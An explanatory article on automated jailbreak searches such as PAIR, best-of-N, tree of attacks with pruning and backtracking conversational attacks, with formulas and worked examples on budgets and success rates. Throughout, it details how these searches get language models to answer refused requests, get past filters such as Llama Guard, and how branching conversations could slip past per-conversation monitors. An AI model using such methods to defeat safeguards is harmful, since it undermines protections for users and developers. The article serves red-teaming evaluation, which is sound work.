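# Tree-search jailbreak attacks and how to report the attacker's budget when testing defences

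## What is an automated jailbreak search, and what does it need?

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets an AI model to answer a request its developer wants it to refuse. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to decline requests for things like malware or help with violence, and many also put filters around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model family released that July, defines jailbreaks as "adversarial prompts designed to circumvent model refusal training and elicit harmful assistance". Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, count a prompt as a jailbreak only if the model provides the information the original request asked for, so a prompt that gets an answer to a harmless related question does not count.

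Developers attack their own models before release to find such weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. Doing this by hand is slow, and Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that it cannot cover the range of situations a model will meet. Their *HarmBench* provides a standard set of forbidden requests and tools for testing with them. A program can run one attack on hundreds of requests and repeat it after every change to the defence. Mehrotra and colleagues add that an automated attack needs no expertise from the person who launches it, so its success exposes a more serious flaw than a skilled human's success would.

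OpenAI used computation equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It ran new rounds for the later GPT-6 Astra with its latest internal attack systems. People are still better at finding jailbreaks in some settings. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared an automated search with human competitors on a selected group of defences and scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the humans collectively succeeded in all of them.

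### The parts of a search

Every search starts with a request for forbidden content, which evaluators usually take from a published set such as HarmBench. The target is the model under attack, together with any filters around it. In many searches, a second language model, called the attacker model, writes and revises the prompts. Evaluators tend to choose an attacker model without safety training, because one that refuses to write prompts makes the measurement unreliable.

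Two further parts score the replies, and they are easy to confuse. The search judge scores replies while the attack is running, and the search uses those scores to decide what to do next and when to stop. The final judge decides whether a reply was a success for the published result. Either judge may be a language model, a simple rule or a person. Some researchers use one judge for both jobs. Mazeika and colleagues object to this because an attack that tries to raise a judge's score will also find replies that the judge scores wrongly, and nobody will notice those errors if the same judge grades the result.

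*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how much an attack's measured success can depend on whether a separate judge checks the results. The study ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models. A single model scored replies during each attack, and afterwards a panel of five models from different companies reviewed every apparent success, which counted only if four of the five agreed. The panel upheld 59.9% of the apparent successes from a tree search against Fable 5, but only 15.5% of those from a simpler search against Opus 4.8. The search judge's count alone would have overstated the simpler attack's success more than sixfold.

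Final judges make mistakes too. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes a blind audit in which people read 500 responses. When one automated judge, Granite, reported a success on a small model, people considered the response harmful only 14% of the time, compared with 79% for the HarmBench judge.

### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the output. An attacker with intermediate access sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. A black-box attacker in the strictest sense sees only the finished text. An ordinary customer of a commercial model has this last level of access, and it is the one that matters for most of the attacks discussed here.

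The text a user receives may differ from what the model wrote, because a filter can replace it. Mehrotra and colleagues tested models behind Llama Guard, a classifier that labels responses as safe or unsafe. The attacker received the model's response if Llama Guard approved it and a stock refusal otherwise. The model may therefore have written the whole forbidden answer even when the attacker saw only a one-line apology, the same kind the model gives when it declines. The delivered response is the text that reaches the user after all filters, and it is the only output a black-box attacker sees.

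A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the target included. OpenAI's published jailbreak test for GPT-5.6 attacks the model directly, without the full set of production safeguards, some of which can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI states that the test measures one layer of protection. Customers use the model with several layers in place.

### PAIR, a single chain

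The simplest search that makes use of replies is PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, built it as a loop of four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a prompt intended to obtain the request.
2. The program sends the prompt to the target and collects the reply.
3. The search judge marks the reply as a success or a failure.
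4. After a failure, the program gives the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker model, which writes a revised prompt.

The loop ends at the first success or after a fixed number of rounds. The attacker model keeps the whole history of the chain in view. The target keeps none of it and meets every prompt as if it were the start of a new conversation. (Other attacks work through one long conversation, in which the target does remember earlier turns.)

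Chao and colleagues ran 30 such chains of at most three rounds for each request, so the target gave at most 30 × 3 = 90 responses per request. They kept the chains short because most successes came in the first or second round. Chains of more than 50 rounds did worse because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. Out of 100 requests, PAIR succeeded on 88 against the open model Vicuna, 48 against GPT-4 and none against Claude 2.

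Llama Guard served as both search judge and final judge in these experiments. Chao and colleagues had compared six candidate judges with the majority view of three expert annotators on 100 examples. Llama Guard missed 47% of the real jailbreaks but raised a false alarm on only 7% of the harmless replies, and they preferred a judge that is cautious about labelling a reply a jailbreak. False alarms are especially damaging in a search because each additional reply is another chance for one.

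The targets are long out of date, but researchers still run PAIR's loop as a baseline in 2026. Mehrotra and colleagues turned its chain into a tree by adding branching and pruning.

### Attacks that ignore the reply

Unlike PAIR, two other methods don't use the target model's replies. One sends a fixed list of prompts or templates that worked on an earlier model. This takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but the attack ends when the list runs out.

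The other is best-of-N sampling. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) apply a random combination of small surface changes to a request, send the result to the target and grade the response. If it fails, they apply a new random combination to the original request, up to a limit of N tries. The method uses no attacker model, and failed replies don't influence later prompts. With N set at 10,000, it succeeded on 78% of 159 HarmBench requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.6% when each request was sent once, unchanged. The researchers checked every flagged response by hand. When they resent successful prompts, these produced a harmful response only about 20% of the time. The method therefore works largely by sampling many times from a target whose answers vary, and much less by finding an unusually effective prompt.

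The evidence is mixed on whether attacks that read replies beat attacks that do not. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven attacks the same access to five targets, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3.1 family. With up to 100 responses per request, best-of-N succeeded on an average of 81.3% of requests and PAIR on 60.8%. A fixed set of eight templates reached 90.7%.

Franco's results for fixed transformations of the request point the other way. Their success rates were near zero against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while searches that used the target's replies still succeeded on several percent of requests. The two studies used different templates and final judges, and Franco's targets are much newer. My best guess is that the newer targets are the main cause of the difference, since developers can train a new model against any template that is already public, but neither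 study isolates the cause.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers often use "adaptive" for two different properties of an attack. Franco applies it to reply-driven attacks, in which an attacker model rewrites its prompt in response to refusals. Nasr and colleagues reserve it for defence-aware attacks, made by attackers "who explicitly modify their attack strategy to counter a defense's design". *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a study of how attacks fool automated judges, lists attackers who know the system prompt or the filtering rules separately from those who watch the replies and change later turns.

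An attack can be reply-driven without being defence-aware, as PAIR was in its own test against defences. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR on undefended models, then sent the finished prompts to defended ones. On Vicuna, a defence called SmoothLLM, which tries randomly altered copies of each prompt, cut PAIR's success rate from 88% to 39%. Because the search used replies only from models without the defence, the 39% measures how often ready-made prompts get past SmoothLLM. It doesn't show how well PAIR would do with the defended model inside its loop, let alone how well an attacker who had studied SmoothLLM would do.

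Knowing how a defence works can make an attack more successful. Nasr and colleagues tested this on MELON, a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf. Their search reached a success rate of 76% without any information about how MELON works, and 95% when they supplied a full description. Across twelve defences, their tuned attacks exceeded 90% in most cases, although most of the originally reported success rates were near zero.

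Reply-driven attacks also differ in how much they use the replies. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) breaks five conversational attacks into their parts. Three plan their prompts before the conversation begins and use the replies only to decide whether to retry, repair a prompt or move on. The other two write each new prompt based on the conversation so far.

### Counting successes

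The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which the attack succeeds at least once. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading, because it suggests the share of individual attacks that succeed. In one published comparison they examine, the method that scored 0.89 had sampled 392 responses per request and submitted the most promising one to the final judge, while the method that scored 0.31 had sampled and submitted only one.

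A definition that avoids this trap has to state how many tries the attack had. He and colleagues count in target calls, where one call is one response generated by the target, so that asking for five responses at once uses five calls. The budget *B* is the most calls that the attack may spend on one request. Write *G* = 1 if the final judge accepts the response to call *b* on request *i*, and *G* = 0 if not. The outcome for that request is the highest verdict among its first *B* calls, and the success rate is the average outcome over all *n* requests:

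$$s_i(B) = \max_{1 \le b \le B} G(i,b), \qquad \mathrm{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(B)$$

This example uses three placeholder requests, A, B and C, with invented verdicts. The attack succeeds on A at the second call and on B at the fourth, and never succeeds on C. It stops work on a request once it succeeds.

| Calls allowed per request | Requests with a success | ASR | Successes among all responses so far |
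|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0% | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| 2 | A | 33% | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 3 | A | 33% | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| 4 | A, B | 67% | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 5 | A, B | 67% | 2 of 11 (18%) |

The ASR column cannot fall, because another failed call on C does not undo the success on A. The share of successful responses, however, drops twice here.

Published ASR figures use different definitions. Mazeika and colleagues define ASR over test cases, which are individual prompts, and one request may have several. Franco divides successes by attempts. For the tree search, an attempt is one whole search on one request, so the figure is still a share of requests. For the fixed transformations, each request received six attempts, and 80 confirmed successes in 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8 gave a rate of 0.17%. If all 80 fell on different requests, the attack succeeded on 1.0% of the 7,826 requests, a rate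 about six times as high.

ASR is guaranteed not to fall with a larger budget only when the results come from one recorded run, cut off at different points and graded by the same final judge. Between two separate runs, the one with the larger budget can have a lower ASR by chance. This can also happen between two settings of the same attack. For example, PAIR did worse with chains of more than 50 rounds than with shorter ones, even though longer chains allow more calls.

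## How does tree of attacks with pruning work?

Tree of attacks with pruning, or TAP, runs PAIR's loop of writing, sending, scoring and revising a prompt along several branches at once. Mehrotra and colleagues released it in 2023 and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. They had noticed that PAIR's parallel chains all begin with the same empty history, so many of the first prompts follow nearly identical strategies. They had also noticed that most of PAIR's prompts drift away from the original request, so even a full answer would not count as a jailbreak.

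TAP reduces repetition by having the attacker model write several different revisions of each prompt. To limit drift, it checks each prompt before sending it and discards any that have strayed from the original request.

### One round of the search

The search builds a tree whose root holds the original request. Every other node holds one prompt, along with the earlier prompts, replies and scores on that branch. Three settings control the size of the tree. The branching factor *b* is the number of revisions the attacker model writes for each surviving prompt. The width *w* is the maximum number of prompts that survive a round, and the depth *d* is the maximum number of rounds.

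Each round has four steps:

1. For every surviving prompt, the attacker model reads the history of that branch and writes *b* new prompts. Before each one it writes a short note on what to change.
2. An evaluator model compares each new prompt with the original request and deletes those that ask for different information. The target has not seen any of them yet, so this step uses no target calls.
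3. The program sends each remaining prompt to the target once, and the search judge scores the reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a success and ends the search.
4. If nothing scored 10, the program keeps the *w* prompts with the highest scores and deletes the rest, breaking ties arbitrarily.

In the original experiments, GPT-4 did both the topic check and the scoring, with different instructions for each. As in PAIR, only the attacker model receives the history.

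The topic check also helps in later rounds by keeping off-topic prompts out of the history. Mehrotra and colleagues found that after an off-topic prompt, the next one was up to 50% more likely to be off-topic too. They had considered leaving these prompts in the history, thinking the attacker model would learn to avoid them.

### Two rounds with invented scores

This example uses *b* = 3 and *w* = 2, with placeholder prompts and invented scores.

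| Round | Prompt | Revision of | On topic? | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 | the request | yes | 2 | yes |
| 1 | P2 | the request | no | not sent | no |
| 1 | P3 | the request | yes | 5 | yes |
| 2 | P1a | P1 | yes | 6 | yes |
| 2 | P1b | P1 | no | not sent | no |
| 2 | P1c | P1 | yes | 1 | no |
| 2 | P3a | P3 | yes | 4 | no |
| 2 | P3b | P3 | yes | 3 | no |
| 2 | P3c | P3 | yes | 7 | yes |

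The first round uses two target calls and the second uses five. Without the topic check, the total would have been nine instead of seven. A third round would start from P1a and P3c and produce six new prompts.

P1 scored only 2, but one of its revisions, P1a, scored 6. If the width had been 1, the program would have deleted P1 after the first round, so the attacker model would never have written P1a.

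### A beam search that does not backtrack

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) describes TAP as a beam search, a standard computer science method that expands a tree one level at a time and keeps only a fixed number of the best candidates at each level. Microsoft's guide to the version in its PyRIT testing toolkit, *Tree of Attacks with Pruning (Multi-Turn)*, uses the term "breadth-first search with pruning", which is also accurate.

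A beam search never restores a deleted prompt. Suppose every prompt descended from P1a and P3c fails. The search will not go back to P3a, which scored 4, even though one more revision of it might have worked. It will not revise P3 again either, because the attacker model revises only the latest generation of prompts. For the same reason, the search continues from a prompt's revisions even if they all score worse than the prompt itself.

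TAP therefore retries from the surviving branches, and does not backtrack in the strict sense of returning to an earlier point after a branch fails. The attacker model can revive an idea from earlier in its own branch, because its input includes that branch's history, but not the other branches. A larger width lowers the risk of deleting a branch that would have succeeded, but each extra branch kept can add up to *b* target calls in every later round.

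### How many target calls can it make?

A round starts from at most *w* prompts and writes *b* revisions of each. In the early rounds the tree has not yet grown to its full width, so the number of starting prompts is 1, then *b*, then *b*², until it reaches *w*. If the topic check deletes nothing and no prompt succeeds, the total over *d* rounds is

$$N_{\max} = \sum_{r=1}^{d} b \cdot \min\left(b^{\,r-1},\, w\right)$$

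Mehrotra and colleagues set *b* = 4, *w* = 10 and *d* = 10. The first round can make 4 target calls and the second 16. Ten of those 16 prompts survive, so the third round can make 40 calls, as can each of the seven rounds after it. The ceiling is 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340 target calls per request. (The paper gives a simpler and looser bound, *w* × *b* × *d* = 400.)

The searches averaged 28.8 target calls per request against GPT-4 and 22.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, less than a tenth of the ceiling, and these averages include the requests on which the search failed. Many searches ended early because they succeeded, but failed searches also used far fewer calls than the ceiling allows. Against Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, TAP succeeded on only 4% of requests and averaged 66.4 calls. Even if the successful searches had used no calls, the failed ones would have averaged about 69, a fifth of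 the ceiling. The most likely reason is that the topic check deleted most of the prompts.

The settings thus set an upper limit on the number of calls. The number used also depends on how easily the target can be jailbroken, how often the attacker model's prompts stay on topic and when the judge stops the search. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as search judge, the average against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 22.5 calls to 4.4, and the success rate fell from 84% to 4%. The weaker judge kept mistaking failures for successes and stopping the search. A simple rule that looked for refusal phrases did equally badly. A low average number of calls can therefore mean either that an attack is efficient or that a poor judge stops it too soon.

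A program can save time by sending all the prompts in a round at once, but it then uses the whole round's calls even if the first reply is a success. Researchers also run attacks of very different sizes under the name TAP. Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.TreeOfAttacksWithPruningAttack*, the reference page for PyRIT's version, lists defaults of *b* = 2, *w* = 3 and *d* = 5. The formula above would give a ceiling of 24 calls, one-fourteenth of the original. The formula does not fit PyRIT exactly, because PyRIT starts with several branches and the original starts with one root.

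### What branching and pruning contribute

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the two additions separately, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target and 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

| Version | Success rate | Mean target calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| No off-topic pruning | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching (*b* = 1), repeated 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |

Removing the topic check more than doubled the number of calls and lowered the success rate, even though it let more prompts through. The paper's explanation is that off-topic prompts take places among the ten survivors from prompts that still ask for the right thing. The judge's scores can't prevent this because a refusal and an irrelevant answer both get a 1. But the 12-percentage-point drop in success is only six requests out of 50, which could be due to chance, so the evidence that the topic check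 saves calls is stronger than the evidence that it raises the success rate.

Without branching, the attack follows a single chain and makes far fewer calls than full TAP. To make the comparison fair, the researchers ran this version 40 times on each request and counted a success if any run succeeded. It succeeded on 24 of the 50 requests, against 42 for full TAP, and that gap is too large to be due to chance.

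The reason for the gap is less clear. Forty chains of up to ten rounds could have made 400 calls per request, but the average was 33.1. Even if all of those calls went to the 26 requests that failed, each failed request used about 64 calls, or fewer than two per chain. Most chains must have ended almost immediately, probably because the topic check deleted their only prompt. A tree that loses one prompt usually has others to continue from. Branching may therefore help partly by making the search robust to its own pruning, on top of any benefit from trying more varied ideas.

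A smaller experiment, which replaced the 1-to-10 scale with a yes or no, raises doubts about the value of the scores. Every prompt that reaches step 4 then has the same score, because a yes would already have ended the search, so the program chooses the survivors arbitrarily. The success rate was 86% with 23.4 calls, practically the same as before. Ranking the failed prompts by how close they came made no measurable difference against this target.

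One reason may be that the program seldom used the ranking. Step 4 deletes prompts only when more than ten remain after a round, which cannot happen before the end of the second round. By then the search may have made up to 20 calls, and the average was 22.5, so many searches must have finished before the ranking could affect them. Scores could matter more against harder targets, where searches run longer.

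### The original results, with and without a filter

Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP against nine models, first without a filter and then with Llama Guard filtering replies during the search. The table gives the share of the 50 requests on which each attack succeeded, with the mean number of calls to the target model in brackets.

| Target | TAP | TAP behind Llama Guard | PAIR, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
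| Vicuna 13B | 98% (11.8) | 100% (13.1) | 94% (14.7) |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% (66.4) | 0% (60.3) | 0% (60.0) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% (23.1) | 84% (23.0) | 56% (37.7) |
| GPT-4 | 90% (28.8) | 84% (27.2) | 60% (39.6) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% (22.5) | 80% (33.9) | 44% (47.1) |
| GPT-4o | 94% (16.2) | 96% (50.0) | 78% (40.3) |
| PaLM 2 | 98% (16.2) | 78% (28.1) | 86% (27.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 96% (12.4) | 90% (15.0) | 81% (11.3) |
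| Claude 3 Opus | 60% (116.2) | 44% (107.9) | 24% (55.0) |

The models and this version of Llama Guard are several generations old, so the success rates don't indicate how well TAP would work against a current system. The figures do show that looking only at success rates can hide a defence's effect. Against GPT-4o, TAP succeeded about equally often with and without Llama Guard, but the mean number of calls tripled when the filter was in place.

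The comparison with PAIR has a similar problem, because the two attacks had different limits on calls per request. TAP's limit was 340, and PAIR's was evidently 60, since it averaged exactly 60.0 calls against Llama 2, where it never succeeded. On most targets TAP succeeded more often with fewer calls on average, so the difference in limits probably did not decide the outcome. The exception is Claude 3 Opus, where TAP led by 60% to 24% but had a larger budget and averaged almost twice as many calls as PAIR was allowed to make.

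The comparison is even harder to interpret when Llama Guard protects the models. PAIR averaged 15.7 calls against the filtered Llama 2 while failing on 96% of requests. If every failed search had run to a limit of 60 calls, the average would have been much higher, so PAIR probably had a smaller budget in that test. TAP's advantage over PAIR on filtered models, which is large for most of the nine, may come partly from having more tries.

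GPT-4 was both the search judge and the final judge for these results, and the researchers measured that it wrongly reported a success in 13% of cases. They therefore also labelled the responses by hand, without knowing which attack had produced them. TAP still outperformed PAIR, but by less. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP's success rate was 76% and PAIR's was 58%, a gap of 18 points compared with 40 under the automated judge. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP's success rate fell from 60% to 42% under the human labels.

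A later test gives better evidence that TAP was not merely tuned to these 50 requests. After finishing the other experiments, the researchers generated 123 new requests and ran the attack on them with the same settings. It succeeded on 85% of them against GPT-4 Turbo, using 28.0 calls on average.

### Newer targets

TAP's success rate now varies widely between targets. In *The Trojan Knowledge*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran it on four models from 2025, using 126 HarmBench requests about weapons, drugs, cybercrime and other illegal activities. Their final judge sorted responses into refusals, vacuous answers, partial successes and full successes. TAP fully succeeded on 82.4% of requests against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 84.9% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on only 9.5% against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B and 10.4% against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

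Wei and colleagues used the same attacker model throughout and kept the number of target calls within the same order of magnitude across attacks. This is a loose limit, but differences in the number of calls are unlikely to explain an eightfold difference between targets on their own. The strictness of the judge matters more for the low success rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a partially successful answer to a further 12.0% of requests, so a judge that accepted partial answers would have more than doubled the attack's success rate against it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, partial answers would have added only 9.6 percentage points to a rate already above 80%.

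Morasso and colleagues also ran TAP against GPT-OSS 120B, using five attacker models at *b* = 3, *w* = 10 and *d* = 10, which allows at most 249 target calls. The success rate ranged from 41.0% with the weakest attacker model, IBM's small Granite 4.0 H Tiny, to 94.0% with the strongest, Kimi K2.5. All five rates are far above the 9.5% that Wei and colleagues found for the same target.

The two studies used different requests, attacker models and final judges. Morasso and colleagues used the 50 AdvBench requests from the original TAP experiments, and GPT-OSS 120B judged its own responses both during the search and for the published result. This could cause the inflation that Mazeika and colleagues warn about. A person checked a subset of the verdicts and agreed with the model fairly well (a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). It is hard to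 say how much of the gap each difference explains.

The results within the study are easier to compare because only the attacker model changed, while the target, requests, judge and settings stayed fixed. TAP's success rate varied by 53 percentage points across attacker models. Model size was a poor predictor of which attacker would do best. Granite 3.3, with 8 billion parameters, reached 88.7%, while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, reached 57.7%.

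Morasso and colleagues ran these tests as a baseline for their own variant, persona-conditioned adversarial prompting, which runs several TAP searches in parallel on the same request. In each search, the attacker model writes as a different invented persona and receives a different set of short descriptions of attack tactics. With six personas, the success rate rose from 57.7% to 97.3% with Llama 3.3 as the attacker model, and from 41.0% to 98.0% with Granite 4.0 H Tiny.

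Six searches also get more chances to succeed, with a maximum of 1,494 target calls instead of 249. The mean number of calls rose from 56 to 90 with Llama 3.3 and from 37 to 169 with Granite 3.3. The study estimated how several ordinary TAP searches would perform in parallel by extrapolating from single searches, rather than running them. However, a separate test suggests that the extra attempts are not the main cause of the higher success rate. Adding only the descriptions of tactics to a TAP search, with no personas and therefore no parallel searches, raised the success rate with Llama 3.3 by 34.7 points, most of the total gain of 39.6.

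The same study also tried pruning new prompts that were too similar to others. This cut the variant's mean number of calls with Llama 3.3 from 90 to 62, while the success rate fell only from 97.3% to 94.6%. Without this step, about a third of the prompts were near-duplicates, so branching alone had not removed the repetition that TAP was meant to fix.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports TAP results on the most recent targets. Its searches succeeded on 8.5% of 7,826 requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. The settings were *b* = 3, *w* = 4 and *d* = 3, so each tree could make at most 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 target calls. An attacker with the original ceiling of 340 calls might do better, although the first round produced more successes than any later one.

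The higher rate for Fable 5.1 does not show that it is easier to break than Fable 5, because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacker model, which also served as the search judge. Fable 5's rate is low largely because it often returned no answer. Among the TAP attempts that got an answer, 9.7% succeeded against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Declining to answer is real protection, but the lower overall rate is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 resists attacks when it does answer.

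Franco's results also show how much TAP improves on an attack that uses far fewer resources, rewording each request persuasively without using any replies. That attack succeeded on 0.4% of requests against Fable 5 and 3.0% against Opus 4.8, well below TAP in both cases. Against Fable 5.1 it succeeded on 7.6%, only about one percentage point below TAP.

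## How do later attacks return to an earlier branch and try another route?

TAP deletes its weaker branches after each round and cannot return to them. Several later attacks keep the branches they leave. When one route fails, they lower its score and resume from an earlier point they had passed over, which is backtracking in the strict sense.

Most of these attacks also search over whole conversations, whereas TAP sends each prompt in a new chat. In a tree of conversations, each node contains the full exchange between the attacker and the target up to that point, so two nodes with the same parent differ only in the latest turn. If a conversation fails at its fifth turn, the attacker can return to the third and continue differently, without repeating the first three turns.

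### What going back means in a chat

A program that uses a chat model through an API resends the earlier turns with every new message. The model responds to whatever history it receives, so an attacker who controls the program can leave a turn out.

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) describes this backtracking in Crescendo, an attack that leads a conversation step by step towards a forbidden request. After each reply, a separate judge checks whether the target refused or a filter was triggered. If so, the program erases its last question from the history the target sees, keeps a copy marked as refused in its own records, and asks a reworded question in the same place. It can do this up to ten times. Ordinary users can do something similar by editing a message in ChatGPT.

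*SEMA-Auto* (2026) puts this in a formula. Let *q* and *r* be the attacker's message and the target's reply at each turn, π the target, and *H* the set of turns still in the history at turn *t*:

$$r_t \sim \pi\left(\cdot \mid \{q_s\}_{s \in H_t},\ \{r_s\}_{s \in H_t,\ s<t}\right)$$

In an ordinary conversation, *H* contains every turn so far. If the target refuses at turn 3 and the attacker deletes that turn, then *H* at turn 4 is {1, 2, 4}, and the target's next reply cannot depend on the refusal. The deleted exchange still used a target call, although the final transcript does not show it, so a five-turn conversation with three deletions took eight calls.

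Backtracking limits vary even between versions of the same attack. *PsychoPass* (2026) ran Crescendo with at most two backtracks per attack, whereas the original allowed ten rewordings, so a success rate for Crescendo means little unless the limit is also reported.

The target may have no sign of earlier failed attempts, but the company running it can still log every call. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 conversational attacks in *SoK* and argue that a monitor must link conversations that share a goal or an opening to detect a branching search, because each conversation may look ordinary on its own. Their experiments cover only attacks that follow a single conversation, so they did not test this.

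In one of those experiments, an attacker gained little by repeating a refused request in the same conversation. On four targets, a direct request succeeded in 34%, 43%, 12% and 5% of cases. Rewording it slightly after each refusal, with the refusals left in the history, raised these rates by only 2 to 6 percentage points. A conversation of similar length that built up gradually succeeded in 44% to 96% of cases. The experiment did not test the same rewordings with the refusals erased, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty came from the refusals.

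### Choosing where to resume

Crescendo goes back one turn at a time. An attack with a tree has many places to resume from and needs a rule for choosing one. Wei and colleagues use such a rule in their own attack, CKA-Agent, which asks the target a series of narrower questions and has the attacker model assemble the answers. The search runs for up to five iterations:

1. The program picks an open leaf, meaning a node that has no children yet and that the search has not closed.
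2. The attacker model writes one to three follow-up questions and the program sends them to the target. An evaluator model scores each question together with its reply. The program moves to the highest-scoring one and repeats this step until the attacker model has enough material, finds the route hopeless or reaches the maximum depth, which is five by default.
3. The attacker model writes a final answer from the replies along that path. If the search judge accepts it, the attack ends.
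4. Otherwise the program closes the last node, lowers the scores along the path and begins the next iteration.

An iteration is therefore a whole trip down the tree and usually takes several target calls.

The rule in step 1 is called UCT, short for upper confidence bound for trees. It adds a bonus to a node's score so that the search does not keep choosing the same promising area:

$$\mathrm{UCT}(v) = f_v + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\mathrm{parent}(v)}}{N_v}}$$

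Here *f* is the node's score, *N* is the visit count, which starts at 1, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. Wei and colleagues use *c* = 1.414. The bonus shrinks as the search visits a node and grows as it visits the node's parent.

After a failure, every node on the path from the root to the closed end gets one more visit, and the program averages a negative penalty into its score:

$$N_v \leftarrow N_v + 1, \qquad f_v \leftarrow \frac{(N_v - 1)\,f_v + f_{\mathrm{pen}}}{N_v}$$

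### A worked example

This example uses placeholder nodes, invented scores and a penalty of −1. In the first iteration, the root gets three children: A (0.8), B (0.6) and C (0.3). The program moves to A, which gets two children, A1 (0.7) and A2 (0.5). It then moves to A1, where the route ends, and the judge rejects the final answer.

The update lowers A1 from 0.7 to (0.7 − 1)/2 = −0.15, A from 0.8 to −0.1, and the root from 0 to −0.5. All three now have two visits. The open leaves B, C and A2 each have one visit and a parent with two, so they get the same bonus, 1.414 × √(ln 2) ≈ 1.18. The search therefore resumes from B, which has the highest score of the three leaves.

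Suppose B gets two children, B1 (0.4) and B2 (0.55), and the route through B2 also fails. The root now has three visits, which raises the bonus for its remaining open child, C, to 1.414 × √(ln 3) ≈ 1.48.

| Open leaf | Parent | Score | UCT after the first failure | UCT after the second failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | root | 0.6 | **1.78** | already explored |
| A2 | A | 0.5 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| C | root | 0.3 | 1.48 | **1.78** |
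| B1 | B | 0.4 | not yet created | 1.58 |

The third iteration starts from C, even though C has the lowest score of the three open leaves. Two failures below the root have given an untried route from the root higher priority than a second attempt inside A or B.

Returning to an earlier branch also saves calls. The first iteration sent five questions to the target, while the second sent only two because the target had already answered the question at B.

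The lowered scores played no part in either choice. In the published algorithm, the penalty cannot discourage the search from returning to unproductive branches, although Wei and colleagues write that it does. The rule compares only open leaves, while the penalty applies to nodes that already have children and to the end node that the program has just closed. If A2 had scored 0.65 instead of 0.5, the second iteration would have returned to the branch that had just failed. Only the visit counts direct the search elsewhere, and they favour leaves near the root because every failed path passes through the root.

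### The standard version of the rule

The penalty does matter in the usual form of this search. The attack in *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts every trial at the root and uses UCT at each level to choose among the current node's children. With the scores above, such a search would first compare A, B and C. A's lowered score and extra visit would give it a UCT value of about 0.73, against 1.78 for B, so the search would leave A's branch whatever A2 had scored.

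MUSE has a different weakness in finding a first success. Its reward is 1 if a conversation ends in a jailbreak and 0 if it does not, and a node's value is its average reward. Until the first success, every value is zero, so only the visit counts guide the search. It therefore spreads its trials evenly and uses failures only as a record of where it has already been. The values become useful later, because the program continues after a success. Yan and colleagues use the nodes with high averages to find the turns at which a conversation becomes risky, and train a defence on those turns.

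*LLaVAShield* (2025), a study of conversations that include images, changes the formula in another way, by blending a node's average reward with the best score found anywhere below it. Several poor replies can pull down the average of a branch that also contains a very promising one, and the added term makes the search more likely to return to that branch.

### How much does going back add?

Wei and colleagues tested CKA-Agent on the same four targets as TAP, using HarmBench and StrongREJECT, another public set of forbidden requests. CKA-Agent fully succeeded on 95% to 99% of requests for every combination of target and request set.

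Most of that success came before the search had returned to any earlier branch. The first iteration typically succeeded on 80% to 95% of requests, and the second typically added 6 to 12 percentage points. These ranges are approximate, since a first iteration at 95% would leave room for only 5 more points. The first two iterations together produced 92% to 95% of all successes, and the other three produced the rest.

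The second iteration may succeed on more requests because it resumes from a chosen point, or only because it is another try. A restart from the root would also have succeeded on some of the remaining requests. If the first iteration succeeds on 85% of requests and all requests are equally hard, a restart would succeed on 85% of the remaining 15%. That would add almost 13 points, slightly more than the second iteration actually added. A real restart would add less, because requests differ in difficulty and those left after a failure are harder than average. The gain per iteration could therefore reflect a large benefit from backtracking or none. A fair test would compare resuming with restarting, using the same number of target calls for each.

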